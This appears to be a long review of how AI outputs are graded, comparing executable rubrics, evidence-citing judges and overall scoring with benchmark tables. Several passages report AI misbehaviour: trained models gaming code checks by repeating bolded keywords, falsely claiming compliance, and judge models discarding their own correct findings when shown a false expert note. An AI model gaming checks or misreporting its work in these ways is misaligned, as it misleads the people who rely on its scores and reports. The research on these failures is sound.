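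The first reply contains none of the listed phrases, and the second contains "ambulance". Adding "hospital" to the list would make the good answer pass, but so would "Rest at home and you'll stay out of hospital". A tool that detects negation could catch "you don't need an ambulance", but the bad answer doesn't negate anything. And if the user writes "my chest feels tight" instead of "chest pain", the program won't apply the criterion.

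The author can add a rule for each of these cases, but people can recommend urgent care, or mention it without recommending it, in an unlimited number of ways. A word limit is much easier to program because there are few reasonable ways to count words.

### How well the programs chose between answers

Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On HealthBench, the better answer came from a physician and the worse one from a model that had received the wrong rubric. A grader was right if it scored the better answer higher, and a tie counted as an error. For each benchmark, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three versions of the programs, for a total of nine.

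| | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pairs | 255 | 94 | 300 |
| Free-text criteria, small judge model | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Executable criteria, median of nine versions | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Executable criteria, best of nine versions | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Direct judgement by GPT-5.5, no criteria | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Dhole and colleagues emphasise that the best executable version beat the free-text criteria on all three benchmarks, but they identified that version only after seeing the results. A developer with no labelled pairs would have to pick a version without knowing which was best, so the median is a fairer guide to what to expect. By that measure, the executable criteria were ahead by 5 points on ArgQuality and 3 on HelpSteer, but behind by 4 on HealthBench.

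The HealthBench result is no evidence that the programs work. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best of nine graders guessing independently on 255 pairs would average about 0.55. The best of the nine program versions scored 0.53, and five scored below 0.50, perhaps partly because of ties. The free-text criteria did no better than guessing either, so the two methods can't be ranked on this benchmark.

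On ArgQuality, the best program and GPT-5.5's direct judgement differ by about one pair in 94. Much of the larger gap, between code and free-text criteria, comes from the form of the verdicts. The free-text judge, Qwen3-30B, could only answer yes or no to each criterion, while the programs awarded a range of points. When the same judge scored each criterion from 1 to 10, it reached 0.81, equal to the median program. The same change raised a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.65 to 0.90, almost matching the best program. Ties explain only part of that rise. Qwen3-14B had 17 ties with yes-or-no verdicts, and if half of them had been decided correctly, it would have scored only 0.74.

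HelpSteer provides the best evidence for the programs. The best of the nine versions chose correctly on about 39 more pairs than the free-text judge, a gap too large to attribute to picking the luckiest version. But the free-text side of the comparison was weak, because the judge was a small open model and its criteria were general definitions of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, which leave a lot open to interpretation. Dhole and colleagues did not turn the specific criteria that physicians wrote for each HealthBench conversation into programs, nor did they have a frontier model grade with the free-text definitions.

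GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison because it both wrote programs and judged the pairs itself. The best of its three program versions scored 0.53 on HealthBench, 0.82 on ArgQuality and 0.74 on HelpSteer. Its direct judgements scored 11, 8 and 5 points higher, respectively. They evidently reflected differences between answers that it had failed to capture in code beforehand.

None of these figures shows that a program gives the right verdict on a particular criterion. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) abandoned an existing set of paired answers and built a new benchmark with a label for each requirement, after finding that people's preference for one answer did not establish whether it had followed the instructions. Similarly, GPT-5.5's programs can pick the stronger argument 81 percent of the time even though their check for "cogency" works partly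 by searching for the letters "so".

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Software is a more favourable setting for executable criteria, because running a program shows what it does, but a repeatable test can still be wrong. Each SWE-bench task gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks it to change the code. The benchmark then runs one set of tests to check that the bug is gone and another to check that everything else still works.

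Some of the original SWE-bench tests were faulty, so OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 tasks as a more reliable measure.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February 2026. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, those that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

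- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions. A working solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and required things that the task description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model can fix the bug it was asked to fix and still fail.
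- The other seven had various faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failure, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16 percent, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

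The faults matter most when comparing the best models. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The highest score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure real improvement.

Models could also pass faulty tests for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that the parameter came from the project's later release notes. The program was correct to return "pass", but the result partly measured what was in the model's training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

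Whether a test is repeatable depends on the computer that runs it. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Some need network access, for example, and others need conflicting software versions. Getting the same result therefore requires the same software and settings around the test, as well as the same answer.

### Auditing and repairing tests

Defenders of executable criteria can reply that the audit shows the method working, because the engineers could identify the exact requirement that made a test unfair, and a developer can delete it. Epoch AI has amended the list of tests for one task, and the benchmark's developers have fixed many of the tasks that would not run properly. Once corrected, a test applies in the same way to every model. A developer can't fix a judge model's systematic mistake by correcting a single line, and a new instruction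 may change the model's verdicts on other criteria.

This is a strong reply, but audits take a lot of work and still miss faults. Each of the 82 faulty tasks had already passed a review by three experts. The second audit needed at least 828 individual reviews to cover about a quarter of the benchmark. It also concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones.

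Auditing a phrase list for medical advice would be even harder. An engineer can check a proposed bug fix by running it, but to find the errors in the urgent-care program, someone would have to collect many differently worded answers and have physicians label them, and the physicians would sometimes disagree.

### Using code only where it fits

A more modest version of this approach is to use code only for the criteria that suit it. In ComplexBench, if a requirement is countable, a judge model first finds the relevant part of the answer, and a fixed rule then checks it. For a 100-word limit on a summary, the model would pick out the summary and the program would count its words. This handles introductory lines such as "Sure, here it is" more precisely than IFEval's loose score, which deletes the first line. However, the verdict is no longer fully repeatable, because the model might select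 a different passage next time.

Wen and colleagues compared the method's verdicts with people's. On requirements that a rule could check, agreement was 95.4 percent with rules and 82.0 percent with the judge model alone. Only 17 percent of the requirements could be checked this way. Agreement on the rest was 86.3 percent either way, so the rules raised overall agreement only from 85.6 to 87.8 percent. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably make fewer counting errors, which would shrink the benefit further.

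Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, divide the work in a similar way. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a judge model handles everything else, such as style and content. A language model wrote the programs, and when the researchers read through them they found almost no errors, in contrast to the programs for "cogency" and "accuracy". They then tested how often each method could identify which of two answers followed the instructions better:

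| Grader | Worse answer broke a length, format or keyword rule | Worse answer broke a style or content rule | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge model only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The scores are low, presumably because ties count as errors here too, but code and the judge model clearly have different strengths.

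The division also helped when Peng and colleagues used the verdicts as a reward in training. The same starting model reached 84.5 percent on IFEval when code and a judge supplied the reward together, 81.7 percent with the judge alone, and 74.7 percent with code alone. The code-only reward did worst even though IFEval consists entirely of code checks, probably because it ignored all requirements about style or content, which made up about 78 percent of the requirements in the training data.

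Checks that cover only part of a task can do worse than slow a model's learning. Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn to satisfy the checks in an executable rubric without giving a good answer, and Pyatkin and colleagues observed this with much simpler checks. They trained a model on instructions that code could check, then asked it how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model never addressed the question and just repeated the keywords in bold, over and over.

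The training had raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model to judge the whole answer. An answer that satisfied some of the code checks gained an extra point if the reward model rated it highly and lost half a point if not. This stopped the model from neglecting the question, and its AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6. But its IFEval score slipped to 86.1, and it lost most of its improvement on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions. Training had raised that score from 25.5 to 44.6, and the combined reward brought it back down to 30.

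## The case for tying each verdict to evidence

A criterion written in ordinary language can still be checkable if the grader has to cite evidence that another person can examine. For example, the grader must still interpret "appropriately recommends urgent care", but it also has to quote the sentence it relied on. Anyone who doubts the verdict can then look at that sentence instead of regrading the whole answer.

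Supporters of this approach expect graders to make fewer mistakes, because they have to look for evidence before they decide, and expect people to find the remaining mistakes faster. Most experiments test only whether graders make fewer mistakes.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passage quoted from the output | The grader credits the output with something it doesn't contain | The passage is there but is false |
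| An outside source, such as a guideline or web page | False statements and citations that don't support them | The source is wrong or out of date |
| A reference answer written by an expert | Omissions and wrong facts | A good answer differs from the expert's and loses credit |
| A record of what an agent did, including its files | The agent reports work it didn't do | The agent did the work, but did it badly |

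A quotation proves only that the output contains certain words. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a model trained on rewards from a judge that only read answers explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of 541 answers, up from 1 before training. Meanwhile, the share of prompts it fully complied with fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent. A judge could quote such a claim word for word and still be wrong about whether the answer complied. Reading alone doesn't always lead to these claims, since a model trained with another reading-only judge made the claim just once.

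Liu and Wang's own judge runs a short program when a criterion depends on counting, and bases its verdict on the result. Unlike ExecRubrics, their method leaves the other criteria to the judge's reading. In one example, a user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and the two answers had 16 and 13. The judge with the program chose the answer with 16 in all six runs, while a judge that only read the answers chose the one with 13 in all six.

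Reference answers let graders check facts they may not know. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote an ideal answer to each question and derived criteria from it. Every criterion had to contain the fact it tested, as in "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "Mentions the capital of Canada".

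Records matter most when an agent's final message doesn't show what the agent did. *Fig* (2026), a system for testing how AI agents behave in games, includes a game where the stated objective is to report an instrument's current reading, but the scoring rewards reporting the previous one. The log shows which reading the player filed, regardless of what the player told others.

### How Rulers works

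Rulers is a method that makes a judge model support its scores with quotations. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, first released it in January 2026 under a different title. It has three stages:

1. **Fix the rubric.** A language model turns a written rubric into 20 checklist items, grouped by traits such as organisation and language. Each item specifies the evidence it needs. "States a clear position" needs a quoted sentence, "Orders reasons in a coherent progression" needs a passage from a paragraph, and an item about overall flow needs a short diagnosis with supporting passages. Software stores this version with a digital fingerprint, and the judge uses it unchanged for every text.
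2. **Grade with quotations.** Software numbers the sentences and paragraphs of the text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites its evidence, and a program checks that the quoted words appear in the place cited. If a trait has n items with marks dⱼ, its raw score is Σ dⱼ ÷ 2n, which the program converts to the rubric's scale.
3. **Calibrate.** A statistical model learns from 200 texts that people have scored how to convert the trait scores into a human score. This corrects for a judge that is stricter or more lenient than people.

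Hong and colleagues show the process on a grade 6 pupil's essay urging people to join a relief programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. The judge gave full marks on the item for a clear position, quoting the opening recommendation, and half marks on the item for spelling and mechanics, quoting "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The four trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3 out of 6, and calibration turned them into a 4, matching the human score.

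### How much the evidence requirement adds

Hong and colleagues compared Rulers with four ways of prompting the same model. These were asking for one overall score, scoring each trait separately, extracting the relevant parts first, and using a checklist without required quotations. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

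| Texts | One overall score, uncalibrated | Best of the four alternatives, calibrated | Rulers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School pupils' argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| English learners' essays (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Rulers is well ahead on both sets of essays. On the other two sets, its lead is about one standard error or less. With Llama models as judges, it is not the best method for summaries.

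The calibration also favours Rulers. Hong and colleagues calibrated the alternatives using only each method's final score, but for Rulers they used the separate trait scores, the judge's confidence and, at least for the pupils' essays, the length of the text. Human raters tend to give longer essays higher marks, so length may explain part of Rulers' lead.

An experiment in an earlier version of the paper comes closest to isolating the evidence requirement. Hong and colleagues removed one part of Rulers at a time, again with GPT-4o mini:

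| | Pupils' essays | Summaries | English learners' essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
| Without the fixed rubric | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| Without evidence checks | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| Without calibration | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |

Removing the evidence checks lowered agreement with human scores by 0.037 and 0.051 on the two sets of essays and by 0.009 on the summaries. If the test sets were about as large as in the current version, the losses on essays are probably real, but the loss on summaries is too small to distinguish from chance. Calibration contributed more than the evidence checks on all three sets, and about twelve times as much on the pupils' essays. Without it, the fixed checklist and its verified quotations agreed with human scores less well (0.26) than a plain request for one overall score does in the current version (0.46).

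Hong and colleagues switched off two components at once, the program that verified quotations and a rule that capped the score when the evidence failed, so either could have caused the small effect of the evidence checks. The experiment also can't show whether checking quotations made individual verdicts more accurate, because people scored only whole texts and didn't label the 20 checklist items.

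### Checking claims against sources

When an output makes factual claims, a grader can check whether a source supports them, in addition to checking whether the output contains certain words. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, established the basic procedure. A language model splits a text, such as a biography, into short statements that each contain one fact. A grader then checks each statement against a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of statements that the source supports.

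This measures precision but not recall, since it ignores what the text leaves out. A biography of Marie Curie with three correct sentences and no mention of her Nobel Prizes would get full marks. Measuring recall requires a rubric or a reference answer. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe DeCE, a method that grades precision and recall separately, and report that it agreed with experts more closely than a judge that gave each answer a single score.

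Grading a research report with citations also involves checking whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests this on 130 tasks that require long web searches, such as finding several pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own grading program with an average of 34 yes-or-no checks. For a wardrobe, a language model extracts the name, price and link from the answer, then compares the name and price with the text and a screenshot of the linked page. An answer with the correct price fails if its link leads to the wrong product.

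The checks form a tree in which some are critical. If the wardrobe fails a critical check, it gets no credit, no matter how many other checks it passes, but the answer can still earn credit for the other furniture. This prevents strengths from making up for an essential failing, as they can when a grader adds up points.

When people reviewed these graders' work, they found 99 percent of it correct. That is higher than any judge's accuracy on RuVerBench, but the tasks were easier to grade. These graders' benchmark included only tasks with objective requirements that a grader could verify from the answer and its cited pages, and its developers spent at least 1,000 hours writing and checking the tasks and grading programs. The result shows how accurate a judge can be on a well-defined factual question when it has the right page, but not how well the same design would work for a criterion like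 "explains the trade-offs clearly".

*EVIDENT* (2026) applies claim checking to agents that operate websites through the screen. A judge first lists what the agent saw, then splits the agent's final answer into claims and matches each claim to items on the list. The judge isn't allowed to fill gaps with common sense or its own knowledge. An agent that guesses a correct price without opening the product page therefore gets no credit for evidence, although a grader that checked only the final answer would pass it. But if the judge leaves an observation off the list, it can't use that observation later and may reject a claim that the agent had good grounds for.

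### Judges that open files and run tools

A judge model that can use tools doesn't have to rely on an agent's account of its work. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built one for software projects. They gave three AI coding systems 55 development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images in a particular folder at a particular resolution. Three experts graded the results separately, then debated their disagreements until they agreed, which took 86.5 hours in all.

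The table shows how often each grader agreed with that consensus. The kappas, calculated here from the published rates, correct for the experts having marked most requirements "not met".

| System graded | Judge model without tools | Judge model with tools | One expert, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT | 84.2% (kappa 0.52) | 88.5% (0.68) | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% (0.25) | 83.9% (0.68) | 84.9% |
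| OpenHands | 60.4% (0.11) | 90.4% (0.80) | 85.7% |

The judge without tools was hardly better than chance on OpenHands. It marked 11 percent of requirements "met", while the experts marked 43 percent, so always answering "not met" would have matched the experts 57 percent of the time. The judge with tools did about as well as a single expert, even though the experts had the advantage of helping to form the consensus.

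Zhuge and colleagues also added the tools one at a time, which shows more directly than the Rulers experiment what evidence contributes. On OpenHands, the judge agreed with the experts 65.0 percent of the time when it could only answer questions about the requirements. Agreement rose to 76.0 percent when the judge also had a map of the project's files, to 82.2 percent when it could read the files, and to 90.4 percent when it had a tool for finding the file that a requirement refers to. They chose the final combination after testing it on these same tasks, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. The tools raised the cost of the whole evaluation only from $29.63 to $30.58, but grading took two hours instead of 11 minutes.

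Later results are similar, though the gains are smaller. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 records of agents searching the web, managing files and databases, and using office software. The researchers recreated each agent's files or database as the agent had left them, so that the judge could inspect them. Giving judges tools raised their F1 score by 0.13 on average, to 0.72. Only two relatively inexpensive models were given tools, so stronger judges may do better.

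Judges that use tools have since become common for grading agents. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers, opens the files an agent produced, views the images and goes back through the record when something looks suspicious. But a judge can be called an "agent-as-a-judge" without basing its verdicts on this kind of evidence. The definition in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a later paper with the same title, would include two judges that revise their verdicts after reading each other's criticisms, even if neither had opened a file.

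### Irrelevant, missing and scattered evidence

A quotation can be genuine but irrelevant. In the Seagoing Cowboys example, the judge gave half marks for "Orders reasons in a coherent progression" and cited a sentence in which the pupil promises "a few different reasons". That sentence shows that reasons will follow, but not their order. The program still counted the evidence as valid because it checks only whether the words are in the cited place. A reader can notice the mismatch in seconds, which would be impossible with a bare score, but few developers read the evidence behind thousands of verdicts.

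Absence is harder to document because a grader can't quote what is missing. The invented reply to the user with chest pain fails "asks about other symptoms" because it contains no questions, which anyone can confirm by reading its few sentences. The criterion about recommending a medicine without asking what else the user takes involves both presence and absence. Quoting "Take an antacid" proves the recommendation, but a grader must read the whole reply to confirm that the question is missing. Confirming an absence is harder in a project with hundreds of files.

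One solution is for the judge to report where it looked. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for office work with many files, instructs the judge to list the paths it inspected, and to fail a criterion if it can't find enough evidence that the agent met it. The list lets another person repeat the search or notice that the judge missed a folder. But the rule about missing evidence can fail an agent because the judge searched poorly. *Fig* avoids this by allowing a third verdict, "insufficient evidence", though this leaves some criteria undecided.

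The rule has the opposite effect on criteria that describe faults. If a criterion reads "deletes a file the user needed" and the judge finds no evidence of a deletion, the verdict is "not met", which counts in the agent's favor. A judge that searches badly will therefore underrate an agent on positive criteria and overrate it on negative ones.

Sometimes the evidence exists but no single passage contains it. On the pupils' essays, a single quoted sentence could support only about 6 of the 20 Rulers items. The others needed a longer passage or a diagnosis of the whole essay, and a diagnosis is closer to an opinion with examples than to proof. Long agent records have the same problem, and judges on RuVerBench graded them less accurately when checking several criteria at once. Tools that locate the relevant file help, as Zhuge and colleagues found, but the judge has to know what to look for.

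### Conflicting and changing sources

An outside source settles a question only if the graders accept it. *Position* found 28 HealthBench Professional criteria that contradict a guideline. In these cases, citing the criterion or the guideline would not show which was right, so the rubric's author should name the source that takes priority.

Sources also change. Shi and colleagues left out shopping and travel tasks because prices, ratings and links change too quickly for anyone to repeat the check later. A correct verdict can seem wrong a few days later, so a grader that relies on a live page should save a dated copy of it.

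### When a judge disregards what it found

The strongest evidence against this approach is that judges can find the right evidence and still return the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four tool-using judges grade records of agents' work from five datasets. They then repeated the grading with one added sentence, a false claim that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The added sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

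In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived whether or not it saw the note. It passed the work without the note, but with the note it deferred to the "expert" and failed it. For the two Claude models, 67 to 75 percent of the harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. Smaller models also invented support for the note or stopped searching as soon as they found something that agreed with it.

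The note was presented as an expert's opinion, so a judge could reasonably give it some weight, but a count of the rows should outweigh it. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the record led judges to reverse about one correct verdict in ten. The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often, not less, in longer investigations.

Developers can reduce the problem by not showing the judge earlier verdicts. Zhuge and colleagues had already found that a memory of past verdicts made their judge worse, because one mistake led to others. Brown and colleagues tried simple countermeasures, which reduced but did not eliminate the harmful changes and also blocked some helpful corrections.

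The database case undermines the first benefit of evidence but supports the second. Someone who sees "failed" next to "all 200 rows migrated" has reason to suspect the verdict is wrong, which they wouldn't have if they saw only "failed".

### What evidence leaves to judgement

Making criteria explicit doesn't remove the need for expertise. Abdoli and colleagues wrote facts into their criteria, but some criteria still required a sense of how a native speaker would understand a phrase. These criteria were the main source of error for all five judge models, and all five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. The best judge's scores differed from the experts' by 10.2 percentage points on average, but only one expert graded each answer, so some of the difference may reflect that expert's own taste.

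Under the urgent-care criterion, the evidence settles the verdict on the reply that told the user to wait an hour. Two graders who accept that the reply gave this advice, and that the invented guideline is to call an ambulance at once, have little reason to disagree that the criterion is not met.

The same method also corrects the phrase search's worst mistake, which was passing the response "An ambulance would be expensive. Take an antacid and see how you feel tomorrow." A grader who has to quote the advice could quote only the second sentence, which no guideline for these symptoms would support.

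The good reply that the program rejected is harder to grade. "Get to a hospital now, and don't drive yourself" is as prompt as the guideline requires, but it doesn't mention an ambulance. One grader may fail it because an ambulance crew can start treatment on the way, while another may pass it because the user would leave immediately. Both would cite the same two sentences. This evidence narrows a vague disagreement about "appropriately" to whether another way of getting to hospital is acceptable. The rubric's author can settle that in one line, but the answer is a medical judgement that neither sentence contains.

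Citing evidence helps least when the user has left out the facts that matter. If the message had been only "My chest hurts, should I take an antacid?", the grader could quote the reply and the guideline accurately but would still have to guess how long the pain had lasted and whether it had spread. Physicians grading HealthBench disagreed roughly twice as often when a conversation lacked information of this kind.

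## The case for overall judgement over lists of criteria

Supporters of overall grading want graders to read the whole AI output and give it one score instead of judging each criterion separately. They compare this to an experienced doctor, who can decide without a checklist whether a patient with chest pain may travel by car. They argue that a list of criteria doesn't capture everything that makes an output good, and that each extra verdict is another chance to make a mistake.

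The chest-pain rubric illustrates the argument about quality, because a reply could earn half the points without mentioning urgent care. The rubric's author could prevent this by requiring replies to mention urgent care, but only if they anticipated the problem.

Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in the total score, which weakens the argument that a longer list gives a grader more chances to be wrong. The median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria. If a grader gets each verdict right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get all 11 right in only 31 percent of cases. But if every criterion carries equal points and the mistakes go in both directions, the score will typically be off by about 0.10 with 11 criteria and about 0.05 with 44. Splitting a judgement further therefore makes random mistakes less harmful, as long as the verdicts stay equally accurate.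 It does not reduce a consistent bias. If every mistake is an undeserved "not met", the score is 0.10 too low on average with either number of criteria.

### Evidence from schools and medical training

Teachers were arguing about lists of criteria long before language models existed. James Popham, an expert on educational testing, complained in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997) that flaws made many rubrics "almost worthless", but wanted to repair them, not abandon them. *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* gives a test for such flaws from Grant Wiggins, another assessment specialist. By this test, the criteria are wrong if a student can score high on all of them and still do the task badly. For instance, an analytical essay can be well organised, accurate and correctly spelled without analysing anything.

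Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, made the more radical objection that the problem is fixing the criteria in advance. Sadler proposed that markers judge the whole piece first and then use criteria only to explain the grade, citing whichever qualities mattered.

Later researchers cite a 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby for the finding that teachers grade more reliably with a rubric than without one. According to advice adapted by HEQCO (2020), Ontario's advisory council on higher education, analytic rubrics are often more accurate when the result concerns one student's strengths and needs, while holistic rubrics are easier and cheaper when it describes a large group. By that reasoning, overall grading suits a benchmark average better than it suits the reward for a single answer in training.

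Medical educators have compared the two approaches directly. Examiners watch a trainee carry out a procedure, then fill in both a checklist of steps and a "global rating scale" for how well the trainee performed. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, pooled results from 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. These are the reliabilities, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

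| | Checklists | Global rating scales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between raters | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 (0–0.84) | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) |
| Between exam stations, each with its own task | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) |

Raters agreed about equally well with either form, so longer lists did not produce more disagreement. The global scales were more consistent in the other two rows, but this may not be an advantage. Item scores can rise and fall together because the items all reflect skill, or because an impressed rater marks everything high. The global scales may also have been more consistent because examiners used the same one at nearly every station, while each station had its own checklist.

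Global-scale and checklist scores correlated at 0.76. In most studies they separated novices from experts equally well, and where one did better it was usually the global scale. This modestly supports overall judgement, but the "global" scales averaged six items, compared with 19 for the checklists, so most were short lists of broad qualities. Also, in 39 of the 45 studies the same rater filled in both forms, so one score could have influenced the other.

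Individual studies vary much more than the averages, apparently because some checklists leave more to interpretation. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, raters used 22 items, such as whether the surgeon had put on a gown, which anyone watching can see. They agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.99. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, raters had to decide whether residents had performed each step correctly and in time, and agreement was only 0.30 and 0.39. "Correctly" is as open to interpretation as "appropriately" in the urgent-care criterion. Agreement was higher, at 0.49, on the clinical part of a broader competency scale. Residents' overall ratings correlated weakly with their scores on a knowledge test (0.27), while their checklist scores had no significant correlation with it.

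Checklists can also be more reliable than global ratings when their items allow more than two answers. This was the case in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, where each checklist item had a five-point scale.

In the strongest result for overall judgement, Regehr and colleagues found that experts' global ratings were more valid than checklists, and that adding a checklist did not improve those ratings. This result depends on the judges being experts, and a judge model may or may not count as one in this sense. Also, nearly all the studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed concerned physical tasks, which differ a great deal from explaining a diagnosis.

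### Three choices that experiments mix together

A developer who wants to grade AI outputs has to decide whether to write criteria, whether to have the judge model assess each one in a separate call, and whether to add up the verdicts. These decisions are independent, though people often treat them as one choice between "a rubric" and "overall judgement". For example, a judge can read ten criteria in one call and give a single score, or it can answer ten separate questions without the developer adding up the verdicts.

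Three studies of judge models test different combinations. They are Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND; Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*; and Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*

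| Method | Written criteria? | Separate verdicts? | Who or what combines them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dev and colleagues: whole rubric | Yes | No | The judge |
| Dev and colleagues: list of items | Yes | Yes, one call each | A sum |
| Dev and colleagues: decomposition | Yes, rewritten by a model | Yes, on a scale | A weighted sum |
| Huynh and colleagues: overall rubric | Yes | No | The judge |
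| Huynh and colleagues: analytic rubric | Yes | Yes, in one call or several | Nothing, in the main comparison |
| Furuhashi and colleagues: no checklist | No | No | The judge |
| Furuhashi and colleagues: checklist | Yes, written by a model | Yes, before an overall verdict | The judge |

Only Furuhashi and colleagues tested a judge with no written criteria. The RAND study's "whole rubric" for essays describes six levels of argument, organisation, vocabulary and grammar in several hundred words, so its success doesn't justify dropping written criteria.

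### What RAND's 9 to 25 points measure

The RAND study, published in April 2026, is the most prominent recent evidence for overall grading. Dev and colleagues tested five judge models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku) on four sets of outputs that experts had scored:

- **PERSUADE:** 235 school pupils' argumentative essays, each with one overall score from 1 to 6.
- **HarmBench:** 596 replies to harmful requests. Three people judged whether each reply complied, and their judgements add up to a score from 0 to 3.
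- **BioTAQ:** 48 answers to specialist biology questions. Three biologists graded each answer against its own list of 1 to 22 items.
- **TwistDNA:** 70 records of AI agents trying to obtain a DNA sequence from a supplier. A biologist gave each one a score from 0 to 6.

They compared five ways of instructing the judge:

- **Whole rubric:** one call contains the task, the output and a description of every score level, and the judge returns a single score.
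- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to one item per call, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Decomposition:** OpenAI's o4-mini turns the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, each with its own scale. An algorithm then sets their weights to minimise error on 85 examples that models had written and scored.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples.
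- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the instructions that give the lowest error on model-written examples.

The measure is normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' scores as a share of the scale. An error of 0.13 on the essays is roughly two-thirds of a point.

Dev and colleagues report as their main finding that the whole-rubric method cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker judge models, and they recommend it as the default. The weaker models also used the whole rubric, so the reduction measures the benefit of a better judge, not of keeping the rubric whole. The baseline on HarmBench was Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, and on TwistDNA it was GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller and cheaper model.

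The errors below are averages over the five judges, calculated from the figures in the study's appendix. "Split" means decomposition for the essays and HarmBench, and the list of items for the other two.

| | How the experts scored | Whole rubric | Split | Judges that did better with splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSUADE | Overall | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0 of 5 |
| HarmBench | Overall | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0 of 5 |
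| TwistDNA | Overall | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0 of 5 |
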